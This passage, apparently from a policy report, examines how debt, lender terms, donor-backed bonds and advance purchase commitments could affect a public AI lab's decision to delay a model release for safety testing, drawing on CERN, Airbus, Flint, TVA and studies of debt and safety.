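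Stewart Myers described a related problem, debt overhang, in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1977). Owners of a heavily indebted company may turn down a good investment because most of the benefit would go to its lenders. They might therefore refuse the testing even if it caused no delay. Suppose it costs the owners €50 million in staff and computing time, and brings them €30 million and the lenders €120 million. The owners would refuse because they would lose €20 million, even though the two groups together would gain €100 million. The public would lose far more from the refusal.

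These theories fit a public lab less well than a private one. A public lab's managers don't keep the profits when a gamble succeeds, so they have less reason to take one. But if managers expect to lose the lab unless it releases a model by June, an accident would leave them little worse off, whoever owns the shares. Much also depends on whether the state would let the lab go bankrupt or would compensate the accident's victims itself.

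### Lenders as a restraint

Unlike the gambling owners, lenders prefer caution, because the most they can earn is their interest and they can lose everything they lent. In the example of the two plans, they get their full €10 billion under the cautious plan and an average of €7 billion under the bold one. Lenders who foresee the owners' incentive to gamble will charge more interest or ask for covenants. Jensen and Meckling pointed out that the owners then pay for their own bad incentives, and so have a reason to accept limits on what they can do.

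In the base case, lenders with €4 billion at stake would value the extra testing at €120 million. They could require an independent evaluation before any release, and they would lose little from a six-month delay as long as the lab kept paying interest. A bank that understood AI risk might therefore oversee the lab more strictly than its own board would.

The lender would still ignore the €95 billion of harm that neither it nor the lab would pay for. Its caution also disappears if someone else guarantees the loan. Hyperion's lenders can rely on Meta's guarantee if Meta leaves, so they have little reason to ask how anyone tests the models trained there. A state guarantee would have the same effect on a public lab's lenders. Van Nieuwerburgh also cites early evidence that some lenders now write data-centre mortgages to sell them on, and warns that such lenders may check borrowers less carefully.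 The lender most likely to restrain a lab would be a single one, such as a public development bank, that held an unguaranteed loan to maturity. Even that lender might stop urging caution if the lab ran short of cash and a release offered the best chance of repayment. Theory alone can't settle which of these forces is stronger, though statistical studies of indebted operators offer some evidence.

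### Debt that donors repay

A public body can borrow billions without giving the people it funds a deadline. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation, or IFFIm, raises money for Gavi, an alliance that pays for childhood vaccines in poorer countries. Suppose a government promises $100 million in ten yearly payments. Without IFFIm, Gavi could spend $10 million of it a year. IFFIm sells bonds backed by the promise, gives Gavi most of the money at once and repays the bondholders as the yearly payments come in. According to IFFIm (2026), eleven governments have made legally binding pledges of about $9.7 billion, payable through 2037, and the bonds have raised $11.3 billion since 2006. That exceeds the pledges partly because IFFIm uses some of the proceeds to repay older bonds.

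A six-month delay in a vaccination campaign changes neither what IFFIm's donors owe nor when its bondholders are paid. The bondholders worry about whether the donors will pay. IFFIm lost its top credit rating in 2012, after the financial crisis had led rating agencies to downgrade its largest donors (IFFIm, 2024). The agencies name donor support as the main reason for its current rating.

To stay this safe, IFFIm borrows less than it could. In June 2024, its debts could not exceed 73.4 per cent of the present value of its pledges, which is their value after discounting for the wait until the money arrives. A lab that wanted to borrow €10 billion on the same terms would need pledges with a present value of about €13.6 billion. IFFIm also keeps enough cash to cover a year of interest and repayments.

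Gavi is only partly comparable to an AI lab, because it pays for vaccination programmes and does not develop the vaccines. IFFIm is good evidence that a funder can borrow without putting the recipient under time pressure, but not that a developer would use that freedom for testing. The sums are also smaller. Eleven governments have pledged $9.7 billion to IFFIm over three decades, while the *CERN for AI* plan needs €30 to 35 billion in its first three years.

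A donor-repaid bond also spends future donations early. The first one, in 2006, raised $1 billion and gave Gavi almost seven years' worth of pledges at once. Vaccinated children stay vaccinated, but a lab's chips wear out or become outdated within about four years. The lab would have to ask its donors to fund new chips while they were still paying for the first ones, and the donors might well want to see a successful release before agreeing. The time pressure would then come from the need for new pledges instead of from the bondholders.

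### A collider, a bank loan and an accident

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a closer match for a public AI lab. Governments control it, and it has borrowed to build machines at the limit of what is technically possible. In 2001 its managers revealed that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would cost 850 million Swiss francs more than its 2.6 billion budget (Physics Today, *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike*, 2001). CERN covered the gap by cutting other research and spreading its payments until 2010, while delays in industry pushed the start back two years, to 2007 (Physics Today, *Recipe for LHC Success*).

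CERN also borrowed €300 million for the Large Hadron Collider from the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lending bank. EIB's *Large Hadron Project, CERN* (2002) puts the project's total cost at about €2.5 billion, so the loan covered roughly an eighth. The loan wasn't an emergency measure, because CERN's governing council had foreseen one when it approved the collider in 1996 (CERN, 2002).

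On 19 September 2008, nine days after the collider's first beam, engineers were raising the current in the last circuit they had to test when an electrical connection between two magnets failed and helium flooded into the tunnel. CERN Courier reported that they had already commissioned the other seven of the machine's eight sectors. The next day, CERN estimated in *Incident in LHC sector 3-4* (2008) that the collider would be out of action for at least two months.

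CERN first planned to make up the lost time by skipping a scheduled test run at intermediate energy and restarting at full power in spring 2009. "We are not behind schedule for 7 TeV", its spokesman said in Physics World's *LHC on hold until spring of 2009*, referring to the full energy of each beam.

The investigation changed that plan. By December, engineers had found that the machine's pressure-relief devices were too small for such a large leak, according to CERN's *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008). They were removing 53 magnets for inspection and repair. They also planned to lay about 160 kilometres of cable for a new detection system and would eventually enlarge the relief openings 40-fold. The collider did not restart until November 2009, 14 months after the accident.

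Even then, CERN kept the collider below full energy. *Better in the long run* (Myers, 2010), by CERN's director for accelerators, explained that the machine could run at half its design energy without risk, but that going higher would need more work in the tunnel. CERN chose a long run at the lower energy, followed by a single long shutdown for repairs. A year later, with the collider running well, it postponed the shutdown by another year. *LHC to run in 2012* (CERN Bulletin, 2011) quoted the director general on the "real chance" of exciting new physics. The scientists were eager for results even though they had no product to sell, but CERN still kept the machine below full energy while they looked for them.

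None of these accounts mentions a lender pressing CERN to hurry, and a lender would have had little reason to. Member states were due to provide about 1.09 billion of the 1.27 billion francs CERN expected to receive in 2010, and a delay to the collider would not reduce what they owed. CERN was the legal borrower, but in practice taxpayers backed its debts.

But the EIB loan is weak evidence, because CERN may have paid it off before the accident. It does not appear among the debts in CERN's *Medium-Term Plan for the period 2011-2015 and Draft Budget* (2010). A loan from Fortis Bank is a better test. CERN proposed this loan in 2006 to repay a debt to its own pension fund. It still owed the bank about 406 million francs at the end of 2010 and did not expect to finish paying until 2026. The loan was unrelated to the collider's start date, so a delay to the collider gave the bank no reason to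 worry. The EIB lent CERN another 250 million francs in 2016 for an upgrade, according to EEAS's *EIB and CERN sign EU-backed loan worth 250 million CHF* (2016).

The accident also differed from the kind an AI lab might cause. It damaged CERN's own machine and injured nobody, so CERN bore most of the cost and had a strong reason to prevent another. The lab in the base case would bear only a twentieth of the cost of an accident.

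The financial pressure on CERN's maintenance came from its members. After they declined to approve its plan in June 2010, CERN produced a revised one that assumed 135 million francs less from them by 2015. The revised plan cut extra spending on repairing and renewing older accelerators from 30 million to 20 million francs a year, at which rate the existing list of work would take 20 years. The managers conceded that slower work increased the risk to all the laboratory's activities, but considered the extra risk "not to be unacceptable". A taxpayer-funded lab can therefore be free of pressure from creditors and still have to spend less on the maintenance that keeps it safe.

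### Loans that a levy on sales repays

Airbus offers a model in which repayment depends on the borrower's success. Tan and colleagues credit state backing with giving the company the stability to take on complex aircraft. Much of that backing was repayable launch investment. European governments lent Airbus part of the cost of developing a particular aircraft, and Airbus repaid them through a levy on each one it delivered. If it delivered too few, the governments did not recover all their money.

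Governments provided launch investment for the A380, a double-decker airliner. It reached its first airline in 2007, well over a year late, and in 2019 Airbus announced that it would stop making the plane for lack of orders. The lending governments bore part of the loss, whereas under an ordinary loan Airbus would have owed the same sum on the same dates however many aircraft it delivered.

A levy on sales puts less pressure on a lab's release decision than fixed debt does. If a government takes a fifth of all sales, a six-month delay costs the lab a fifth less, because the government shares the lost income. An accident that ended sales would also cost the lab a fifth less. Since both losses shrink in the same proportion, the decision stays the same. A levy adds pressure only if interest builds up before the first sale, or if the lab must pay a minimum amount by a certain date.

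The arrangement also has drawbacks. A company that doesn't have to repay its loan if a project fails has more reason to attempt very ambitious projects, for which demand may never appear. A government that recovers its money only through sales has a financial reason to want an early release, which creates a conflict of interest if it also regulates the lab. The United States complained about the loans, and in the long trade dispute that followed, the World Trade Organization found that they included subsidies.

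Airbus's record can't show how such loans would affect a lab's testing, because aviation authorities decide whether an aircraft is safe to deliver, while most AI labs decide for themselves whether a model is safe to release. Airbus could not deliver an A380 to an airline until the authorities had certified the design, however much it needed the money.

### Terms that leave room to wait

A lab that has to repay its own debts can still negotiate for time, most simply by borrowing the interest in advance. In the base case, the lab would borrow about €10.26 billion to have €10 billion to spend and six months' interest set aside. If it paid 5 per cent interest on the extra €256 million and earned 3 per cent on it in the bank, holding the reserve would cost about €5 million a year.

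That is cheap protection against default, but it may not change the release decision. If the lab can keep whatever it doesn't spend, waiting six months still uses up about €250 million that it could have spent on something else. The lab could treat the delay as free only if unspent money had to go back to a government or into a fund for safety work alone.

A larger reserve works in the same way, and short asset lives make it expensive. IFFIm holds a year of debt service in reserve. For the lab, that would be €0.71 billion on the 25-year loan and €3.67 billion on the three-year one. With the same 2-point gap between the rate the lab pays and the rate it earns, holding the reserve would cost about €14 million a year on the 25-year loan and €73 million on the three-year one. The three-year borrower would also have to raise an additional sum equal to more than a third of the loan and keep it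 in the bank.

A loan contract could let the lab postpone payments without defaulting when it delays a model for safety tests. Some countries exposed to hurricanes have borrowed on similar terms, which let them postpone payments after a severe storm. A severe storm is easy to verify, but a lab whose model was late for other reasons might claim that it needed more safety tests. Lenders would probably want an outside evaluator to confirm the reason for the delay.

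If interest keeps building up during the pause, the lab avoids default but still loses €250 million by waiting. Its decision would change only if the lender waived the interest or a government paid it. A lender who saw a one-in-five chance of a six-month pause would want at least €50 million for such a waiver, and more if it distrusted the lab. Investors charge heavily for unusual terms. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the 6.58 per cent rate on Hyperion's debt was at least a percentage point higher than Meta would have paid on ordinary bonds, adding over $5 billion in interest over the debt's life. Meta paid that premium mostly to keep the debt off its balance sheet, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of a pause clause.

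Under the regulated asset base that Tan and colleagues suggest, a delay would not interrupt the lab's income if the regulator let it charge customers before the release. The regulator could also add the interest that builds up during an approved testing period to the asset base. Recovering €250 million over three years at 5 per cent interest would cost customers about €92 million a year.

Customers would then be paying for a model they could not yet use, and for any testing that dragged on because nobody at the lab had a reason to finish it. The regulator would have to judge how much testing was enough, the same judgement that makes the release decision hard. The arrangement also needs customers who can't easily leave. Households have to buy electricity through the local network, but an office that dislikes a public lab's charges can switch to Claude or DeepSeek the same day. A government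 could prevent that by requiring public bodies to buy from the lab or by charging everyone a levy, but most of the money would then come from taxpayers, much as it does with a tax-backed bond.

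## Whether debt makes operators less safe

In theory, debt could make a lab either more reckless or more careful. Economists have looked for the effect in factories, mines, airlines, hospitals and water systems, where there are good records of both finances and accidents. Most find that safety suffers when operators run short of money. It is less clear that debt itself is the cause, because an operator can also run short when nobody will lend to it.

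### Why a simple comparison misleads

Indebted companies could have more accidents even if debt did no harm. A badly run company may borrow to cover its losses and also neglect its machines. Heavy machinery injures people and is also good security for a loan. A fast-growing company borrows to expand and fills its plants with inexperienced staff. Accidents also cost money, so a company may borrow because it had an accident. Other errors hide a real effect of debt. For example, spending on safety uses up cash, so a careful company can look short of money.

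Researchers can remove some of these errors by comparing each operator with itself over time. If a factory has always had dangerous machines, they can't explain why injuries rose the year after its debt did. But this comparison doesn't help if new managers caused both increases. A better method is a natural experiment, in which researchers find an event that changed some operators' finances for reasons unrelated to their safety, and compare those operators with similar ones it didn't affect.

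### Injuries at work

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) used both methods. Cohn and Wardlaw matched company accounts to a US government survey of workplace injuries from 2002 to 2009, which covered 25,380 workplaces at 2,251 companies. About 7,900 of the workplaces appeared more than once, so they could follow these over time. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), injuries per hour worked were 5.6 per cent higher the next year. For 1,000 workers with an average injury rate, that means about 44 injuries a year instead of 41. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5 per cent.

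Higher debt predicted more injuries for at least two years afterwards, but injuries did not predict higher debt later. This makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt. Cohn and Wardlaw still warn against reading the result as strong evidence that debt causes injuries, and turn to three natural experiments.

| Event | Companies affected | Change in injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
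| A US tax holiday on foreign profits after 2004 | Those with profits abroad, which they could now bring home cheaply | 8.7% fewer | The result was less clear when they compared workplaces only within the same industry |
| The credit freeze of 2007–08 | Those with large debts due within a year | 11.9% more | Injuries at affected and unaffected workplaces were already following different trends |
| Changes in the oil price, 2002–09 | Oil producers that also owned other kinds of workplace | 8.4% fewer when the oil business brought in more cash | Only 150 affected workplaces, belonging to 19 companies |

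The percentages describe the effect of a change in yearly cash flow equal to about 15 per cent of a company's assets. The actual changes were smaller. The tax holiday gave companies cash equal to about 4 per cent of their assets on average, and injuries fell by only about 2.4 per cent. In the tax and oil cases, the effect was stronger at companies with more debt. All three experiments found effects in the same direction and mostly involved different companies, so a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain them all.

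Randall Filer and Devra Golbe, however, found in 2003 that companies with more debt had fewer violations of US workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, that the study did not compare each workplace with itself over time, and that a company can save money in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) tests the idea that lenders restrain a reckless borrower. It finds that workplaces became more dangerous for ordinary employees when lenders intervened after a company broke a loan covenant, and attributes the harm to pressure to cut costs. Lenders to an AI lab might behave differently, because an accident at the lab could destroy the value of their loan, while a factory worker's broken arm rarely threatens the value of a loan to the factory. But the finding is evidence against relying on lenders for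 safety once a borrower is in trouble.

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) separates the effect of having more cash from the effect of producing something more valuable, which the other studies tend to mix. It found that injuries and safety violations at American metal mines rose substantially when metal prices rose, even though the mines were earning more. Each hour spent on safety then meant giving up more valuable metal. Injuries fell when mines received extra cash without any change in the value of their output. A cash injection should therefore make an operator safer only if it doesn't also increase the revenue lost by pausing production.

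### Airlines and faulty products

An airline accident can kill many people outside the company, so airlines resemble AI labs more closely than factories do. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) in the previous year. She controlled for differences such as flight length and for changes over time, including better technology.

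A margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. At the average rate of the early 1980s, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The effect was larger when Rose compared each airline with itself, so it can't simply reflect a permanent difference between good and bad managers. It was strongest among the smaller airlines in her sample. She found no clear effect on accidents at the largest ones, and suggests that they may have had easier access to money or been watched more closely by the federal regulator.

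Rose's main result concerns profit, but her analysis of incidents reported from 1981 to 1986 also included a measure of how comfortably each airline's earnings covered the interest on its debt. Incidents are hazards that stop short of an accident. Medium-sized and large airlines with better interest coverage reported slightly fewer of them, while small airlines with better coverage reported more. Together, the coverage measures did not significantly improve her predictions.

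According to Cohn and Wardlaw's summary, *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* (Dionne, Gagné and colleagues, 1997) found some evidence that debt affected the likelihood of accidents, but only for airlines with negative equity, which owed more than their assets were worth. This fits the theory that owners take more risks when they have little left to lose. It also suggests that an ordinary amount of debt may do little harm.

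Later evidence complicates the link between profit and safety. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their profits were far above or far below their goal. An accident was 7 per cent less likely for every 10 per cent by which an airline missed or beat its goal. Airlines close to the goal were the most dangerous, perhaps because a small saving could decide whether they reached it. If the same is true of AI labs, a milestone harms safety most when it is just within reach, and a lab that has clearly missed one may become more careful again.

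Product recalls are a closer comparison to releasing an AI model, because they involve things that companies have chosen to sell. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Their tests included two natural experiments in which whole industries unexpectedly lost income, which makes bad management at particular companies a less likely explanation. Recalls are an imperfect measure of danger, however, because they also depend on whether anyone finds and admits to a product's faults.

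### Hospitals and water systems

Most public labs would have no private shareholders to pay, so evidence from nonprofit hospitals and city governments matters more than evidence from companies.

*Merchants of death* (Aghamolla, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2022) used the stress tests that American regulators began to impose on large banks in 2012. A stress test estimates whether a bank could survive a severe recession. Tested banks became more cautious and offered hospitals smaller, shorter and more expensive loans. A hospital's patients had nothing to do with when its bank was tested, so the tests make a good natural experiment. The sample covered 3,658 hospitals from 2010 to 2016.

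The affected hospitals responded by treating more patients. Each bed was in use for eight more days a year, and revenue from patients rose by 5.7 per cent. But the number of doctors did not keep up, and the hospitals failed to give the right treatment 14 to 22 per cent more often on five of six measures. Across all affected hospitals, about 1,500 more patients a year had to return within 30 days, and about 860 more died of pneumonia. The hospitals therefore responded to expensive credit partly by pushing for sales, the response a lab's founders would fear most. Aghamolla and colleagues left out government-owned hospitals because these often receive state aid and have different incentives.

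Nonprofit hospitals may cope better with debt than for-profit ones. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Nonprofits Save Lives Under Financial Stress?*, studied 34.2 million patient stays at 542 Californian hospitals from 2004 to 2014. They identified hospitals with more than a fifth of their long-term debt falling due in 2008, when new loans were hard to get, and matched them with hospitals of similar size and total debt. The share of patients who died rose by about 0.1 percentage points more at the hospitals with debt falling due, an increase of roughly 4 per cent. Almost all of this increase came from for-profit hospitals, where the death rate rose by 0.4 percentage points more than at nonprofit hospitals in the same position.

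Patients might have chosen their hospitals differently during the crisis, so Gao and colleagues repeated the test on people who arrived through the emergency department and found an even larger difference. They think cash explains it. American nonprofits are not allowed to pay profits to owners, and they held larger reserves, so they cut medical staff and equipment less. Extra donations or government help did not explain the difference. Aghamolla and colleagues also found less harm at hospitals with more cash. Nonprofit status therefore seems to protect patients mainly when it leaves the hospital with savings, and a new AI lab would start without any.

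Most American water systems belong to local governments. *Municipal Bond Insurance and Public Infrastructure* (Agrawal and Kim, 2021) examines what happened when some of these governments lost access to cheap loans. Before 2007, ten insurers with top credit ratings backed nearly all the insured bonds for drinking water. They promised to repay investors if a city could not, which let the city borrow at lower rates. Eight of the ten had also insured mortgage investments and stopped insuring new city bonds when those investments collapsed.

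Agrawal and Kim compared places that had relied heavily on water-debt insurers that later failed with places that had relied on them less. Geary and Saline counties in Kansas, for example, had each insured about 68 per cent of their water debt and paid about 6 per cent interest. One of the failed insurers covered all of Geary's insured debt, while Saline had split its insured debt between that insurer and a healthier one. Places that had relied more on the failed insurers paid 0.26 to 0.28 percentage points more to borrow, spent 6 to 7 per cent less a year on water infrastructure, and committed 6 per cent more violations of federal drinking-water standards.

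Borrowing costs rose for revenue bonds but not for bonds that a city could repay from any of its income. The effects were stronger where water charges were low relative to debt payments. Both results support the distinction between revenue bonds and tax-backed debt. But these water systems became less safe because they could borrow less, not because they had borrowed too much. A ban on borrowing could make a public lab less safe in the same way if governments didn't replace the money.

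### Flint's pipeline and its river

The city of Flint, Michigan, was involved in a bond deal, a state loan and a dangerous decision. For decades it had bought treated water from Detroit. It then joined the Karegnondi Water Authority (KWA), a regional body building a new pipeline from Lake Huron. The pipeline would not be ready before the Detroit supply was due to end, so officials decided to use the Flint River in the meantime (KPBS, 2016).

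The state had put Flint under an emergency manager, an appointee who held the powers of its elected officials, and state law barred the city from taking on more debt. The Bond Buyer's *New Flint criminal charges focus on Karegnondi bonds* reports that the manager, Darnell Earley, asked in January and February 2014 for permission to commit the city to its share of the pipeline's bonds. The requests failed because Flint's finances were so weak. But the law made an exception for fires, floods and other calamities. The city had a lagoon full of lime sludge, a by-product of treating water, and a cleanup order from the state's environmental regulator could count as an emergency.

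In March 2014 the pipeline authority's lawyer emailed Earley and his colleague Gerald Ambrose that the authority could not issue the bonds until a consent order between the regulator and the city took effect, according to The Bond Buyer's *County Doesn't See Flint Charges Affecting Pipeline Bonds*. The regulator and the city agreed to the order, and Flint promised to repay about 34 per cent of the bonds. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Emergency managers facing charges over Flint's lead-tainted water* puts the city's commitment at $85 million.

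Investigators later alleged in a criminal complaint (State of Michigan, 2016) that the order also bound Flint to use river water, and that the officials knew the city's treatment plant could not make it safe. Courthouse News reports that the deal set an April deadline for the plant to be working. The city switched to the river that month without adding the chemicals that stop water from corroding pipes, and lead from the pipes entered the drinking water.

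Debt continued to affect the city's choices after the switch. In March 2015 Ambrose, by then the emergency manager, postponed $2.24 million of repayments on four older water bonds. The city had set this money aside for its lenders. It would now go towards keeping the water safe and improving its quality, according to the City of Flint's *Flint Emergency Manager Authorizes Bond Restructuring*. The postponement needed the state treasurer's approval (City of Flint, *Order No. 2*, 2015).

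A month later the city took an emergency loan from the state. The Flint Water Advisory Task Force's *Final Report* (2016) found that the loan's terms prevented Flint from returning to Detroit's water without the state's permission, although residents and local officials were demanding the change. Flint did not switch back until October 2015. The loan restriction is the most direct evidence in the case that a lender's terms obstructed a safer choice.

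The task force, which Michigan's governor appointed, nevertheless placed primary responsibility on the state's environmental regulator. The regulator had misread the federal rule on lead, did not require corrosion control, and then dismissed outsiders' warnings. The Network for Public Health Law's *Learning from the Flint Water Crisis* (2020) agrees, and adds that the law also failed to stop the crisis. The known terms of the bond deal did not stop Flint from treating the water against corrosion. Debt can therefore help explain why the city used the river and kept using it, but not why the regulator let the water go untreated.

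Flint's residents also could not vote out an emergency manager. *Inefficiencies in Local Infrastructure*, by Bodéré, Brancaccio and Kang, finds a similar problem in ordinary Californian cities, where water is more polluted if elections are less competitive. The Flint Water Advisory Task Force thought the state should make up for the checks Flint had lost. But it did not examine why the state had approved a new pipeline in a region that already had plenty of water, and asked other investigators to do so. Its report therefore does not establish how much the financing mattered.

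The criminal courts did not settle the question either. Michigan's attorney general charged Earley and Ambrose in December 2016 over the bond deal, calling it a sham in the complaint. Prosecutors dropped those cases in 2019 and started again. The Bond Buyer's *Former Michigan governor, Flint emergency managers face criminal charges over water crisis* reports that in 2021 a grand jury charged both men with misconduct in office and that they pleaded not guilty. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the single judge who had acted as the grand jury had no power to issue charges, and the prosecutions ended in 2023 without either man going to trial.

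Michigan's taxpayers will pay most of the compensation for the Flint water crisis. According to the State of Michigan's *Private activity bond financing approved as part of Flint water settlement* (2021), the state is borrowing to fund its $600 million settlement and will repay about $35 million a year for up to 30 years, for a total of at most about $1.05 billion. Investors in the pipeline's bonds did not risk having to pay such compensation when they decided to lend.

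### A nuclear operator that lives on bonds

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, has funded itself for decades by selling electricity and issuing bonds. The government does not guarantee the bonds, and Congress caps TVA's debt at $30 billion. Because TVA also runs nuclear reactors, it is one of the closest existing parallels to a public lab that finances a dangerous technology with revenue bonds.

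In November 2015 operators at TVA's Watts Bar plant in Tennessee went ahead with a reactor restart although some of them had doubts, and they temporarily lost control of the water level in part of its cooling system. In March 2016 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, told TVA that operators at the plant feared retaliation if they raised safety concerns. It also found that managers outside the control room had unduly influenced the people inside it. In 2020 the commission proposed a fine of about $900,000 over the restart and inaccurate information that TVA later gave it.

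The commission blamed managers' conduct and did not trace it to TVA's debt. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,100-megawatt reactor sells about $1 million of electricity a day, and a company with no debt would also lose that income while its reactor was idle. TVA was also bringing a second reactor at Watts Bar into service at the time, which may have stretched the plant's managers. The case is good evidence that staff at a public body can feel pressure to keep to a schedule and stay quiet, but very weak evidence that debt causes that pressure.

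### How far this carries over to an AI lab

The effects in these studies are much smaller than the one in the base case, where the lab skips its testing altogether. Suppose financial strain raised the chance of a serious AI accident by 5.6 to 11.9 per cent, the range of Cohn and Wardlaw's results for debt and cash. A 4 per cent chance would become about 4.2 to 4.5 per cent, which would cost the public an expected €220 to €480 million or so. Skipping six months of testing costs the public €3 billion in reduced safety. The studies average over thousands of small decisions about repairs, training and staff, and money hardly affected many of them. Their results can't be used to predict what a lab would do when a single decision determines whether it can make a loan payment.

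These cases also concern known hazards with known remedies. Flint needed corrosion control and hospitals needed enough doctors, so more money could have bought more safety. A lab that finds worrying behaviour in a new model may not know what remedy to buy, and may just need time. Extra cash then helps only if the lab doesn't need revenue from the release to replace it. The mining study is the most useful here because it shows that operators can become less safe while they are earning more. A lab whose model is in high demand might feel the same pressure even without debt.

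There are also reasons to expect a stronger effect at an AI lab. Cohn and Wardlaw very roughly estimate that each injury costs a company about $99,000, partly because dangerous employers must pay higher wages, yet companies short of cash still seem to have let injuries rise. A lab would bear a much smaller share of the harm from a serious accident, and outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it had cut its testing. Most labs also have no regulator like those that oversee airlines and nuclear plants.

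Under its state loan, Flint needed the state's permission to stop using the river. A lender that depended on the income from an AI model might demand a similar covenant, forbidding the lab to withdraw the model without the lender's consent. If the lab then discovered a fault after release and withdrawal was the safest choice, it would have to negotiate with the lender while people were still using the model.

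## Advance purchase commitments and what they reward

A lender worries less about repayment if the borrower already has a customer. A government can become that customer by promising in advance to buy the product. The conditions of such an advance purchase commitment largely determine whether it makes a lab hurry.

Under an advance purchase commitment, a government agrees to buy a product at a price fixed before the developer spends its money. The government owes nothing until it has a product to accept, so the developer bears the loss if the work fails. With a grant, the government pays for the work and bears that loss itself. A prize, like an advance purchase commitment, rewards only success, but the winner can collect it without supplying anyone. An ordinary contract usually covers something the seller already makes, at a price settled when the buyer needs it. The government may make the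 commitment to one company, as with many Covid-19 vaccine contracts, or to any qualifying supplier, as in an advance market commitment (AMC).

### Why developers want the price fixed early

Suppose a lab could develop a medical model for €2 billion and then run it for €500 million. The model is worth €3 billion to the national health service, the only possible customer, so building and running it would create €500 million of net value. But once the lab has spent the €2 billion, it is better off accepting any price above €500 million than selling nothing. If the two sides split the difference between €500 million and €3 billion, the price will be €1.75 billion and the lab will lose €750 million. A lab that foresees this won't build the model. If the health service commits before work starts to paying €2.7 billion, the lab gains €200 million and the health service gains €300 million.

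Economists call this the hold-up problem. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, analyse it for a donor who bargains on behalf of a poor country after a vaccine company has already invested. They find that the best design depends heavily on how close the product is to market. The promise has to encourage research when the product is years away, but when it is nearly ready, the greater danger is that the company will build too small a factory.

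The problem is less serious for a lab that sells a general-purpose model, because it can turn to other customers if one government demands a low price. It is most serious for a lab whose models only governments want, or one that is allowed to sell only to them.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

The best-known advance market commitment (AMC) paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, when pneumococcus was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes how the scheme worked. All three authors helped design it.

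Gavi, the vaccine alliance, opened the scheme in 2009. Companies competed for ten-year contracts to supply 73 poorer countries at no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi expected these countries to need 200 million doses a year, and a company that promised to supply a given share of those doses secured the same share of the fund. In the first tender, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, so each secured 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. The money topped up the price of the first doses they sold. Spread over each company's 300 million doses in ten years, it came to $0.75 a dose.

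The donors linked the money to capacity because topping up every dose until the fund ran out would have let a company with no competitors build a small factory and still collect the whole $1.5 billion, only more slowly. In return for the top-up, companies accepted the price cap for the full ten years, so countries could still afford the vaccine after the subsidy ended.

A vaccine also needed prequalification from the World Health Organization (WHO), which checks a vaccine's safety, effectiveness and manufacturing. The WHO neither paid for the doses nor profited from them. A company that rushed out a vaccine without this approval would have earned nothing from the fund.

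By 2016, 60 of the 73 countries were using the vaccine and receiving more than 160 million doses a year. The price later fell to $2.90. In 2019 a third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified at a reported $2 a dose. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccines have saved 700,000 lives.

It is uncertain how many of those lives the commitment saved. Companies were already running late-stage trials of vaccines for developing countries when the donors made their pledge, so the commitment probably did more to expand supply than to start research. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived without it, or at what price.

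The paper's best evidence is a comparison of the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance market commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. At the slower rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. But the comparison covers only two vaccines, which may have differed in other ways that affected how fast they spread. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of the paper, recommends further checks on how robust the estimates are.

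Activists also argued that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that underpaying would have been a much worse mistake than overpaying. They calculate that $3.50 was the better choice even if a $2 offer carried only a 4 per cent risk that the companies would refuse. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90.

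AMCs do not replace grants. The Serum Institute's vaccine also received substantial direct funding, and *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* (Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim, 2025) concludes that such commitments need other measures alongside them. A new AI lab would also need funding up front, because it would have to pay for chips and staff long before it had a model to sell.

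### Deadline, specification and certifier

In the base case, six more months of testing are worth €150 million to the lab. Suppose a government promises to pay €3 billion when it accepts the model, and the lab expects no other income from it. The cost of waiting depends on the terms:

| Terms of the promise | What six months' wait costs the lab | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery by the end of month three | The whole €3 billion | Releases by month three |
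| No deadline | €75 million, at 5 per cent interest | Tests for six months |
| No deadline, but the price falls by 1 per cent of the original sum each month | About €250 million | Releases at once |
| Payment only after six months of independent tests | Nothing, because an early release earns nothing | Tests for six months |

Under the month-three deadline, the lab could still test for three months. If testing reduced the risk evenly over time, the lab would release the model after achieving only half of the reduction, and the expected harm to the public would be €1.5 billion higher.

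Even a small penalty for lateness can change the lab's decision. Without one, the testing is worth €75 million more to the lab than waiting costs. A penalty of about 0.4 per cent of the price per month would eliminate that difference.

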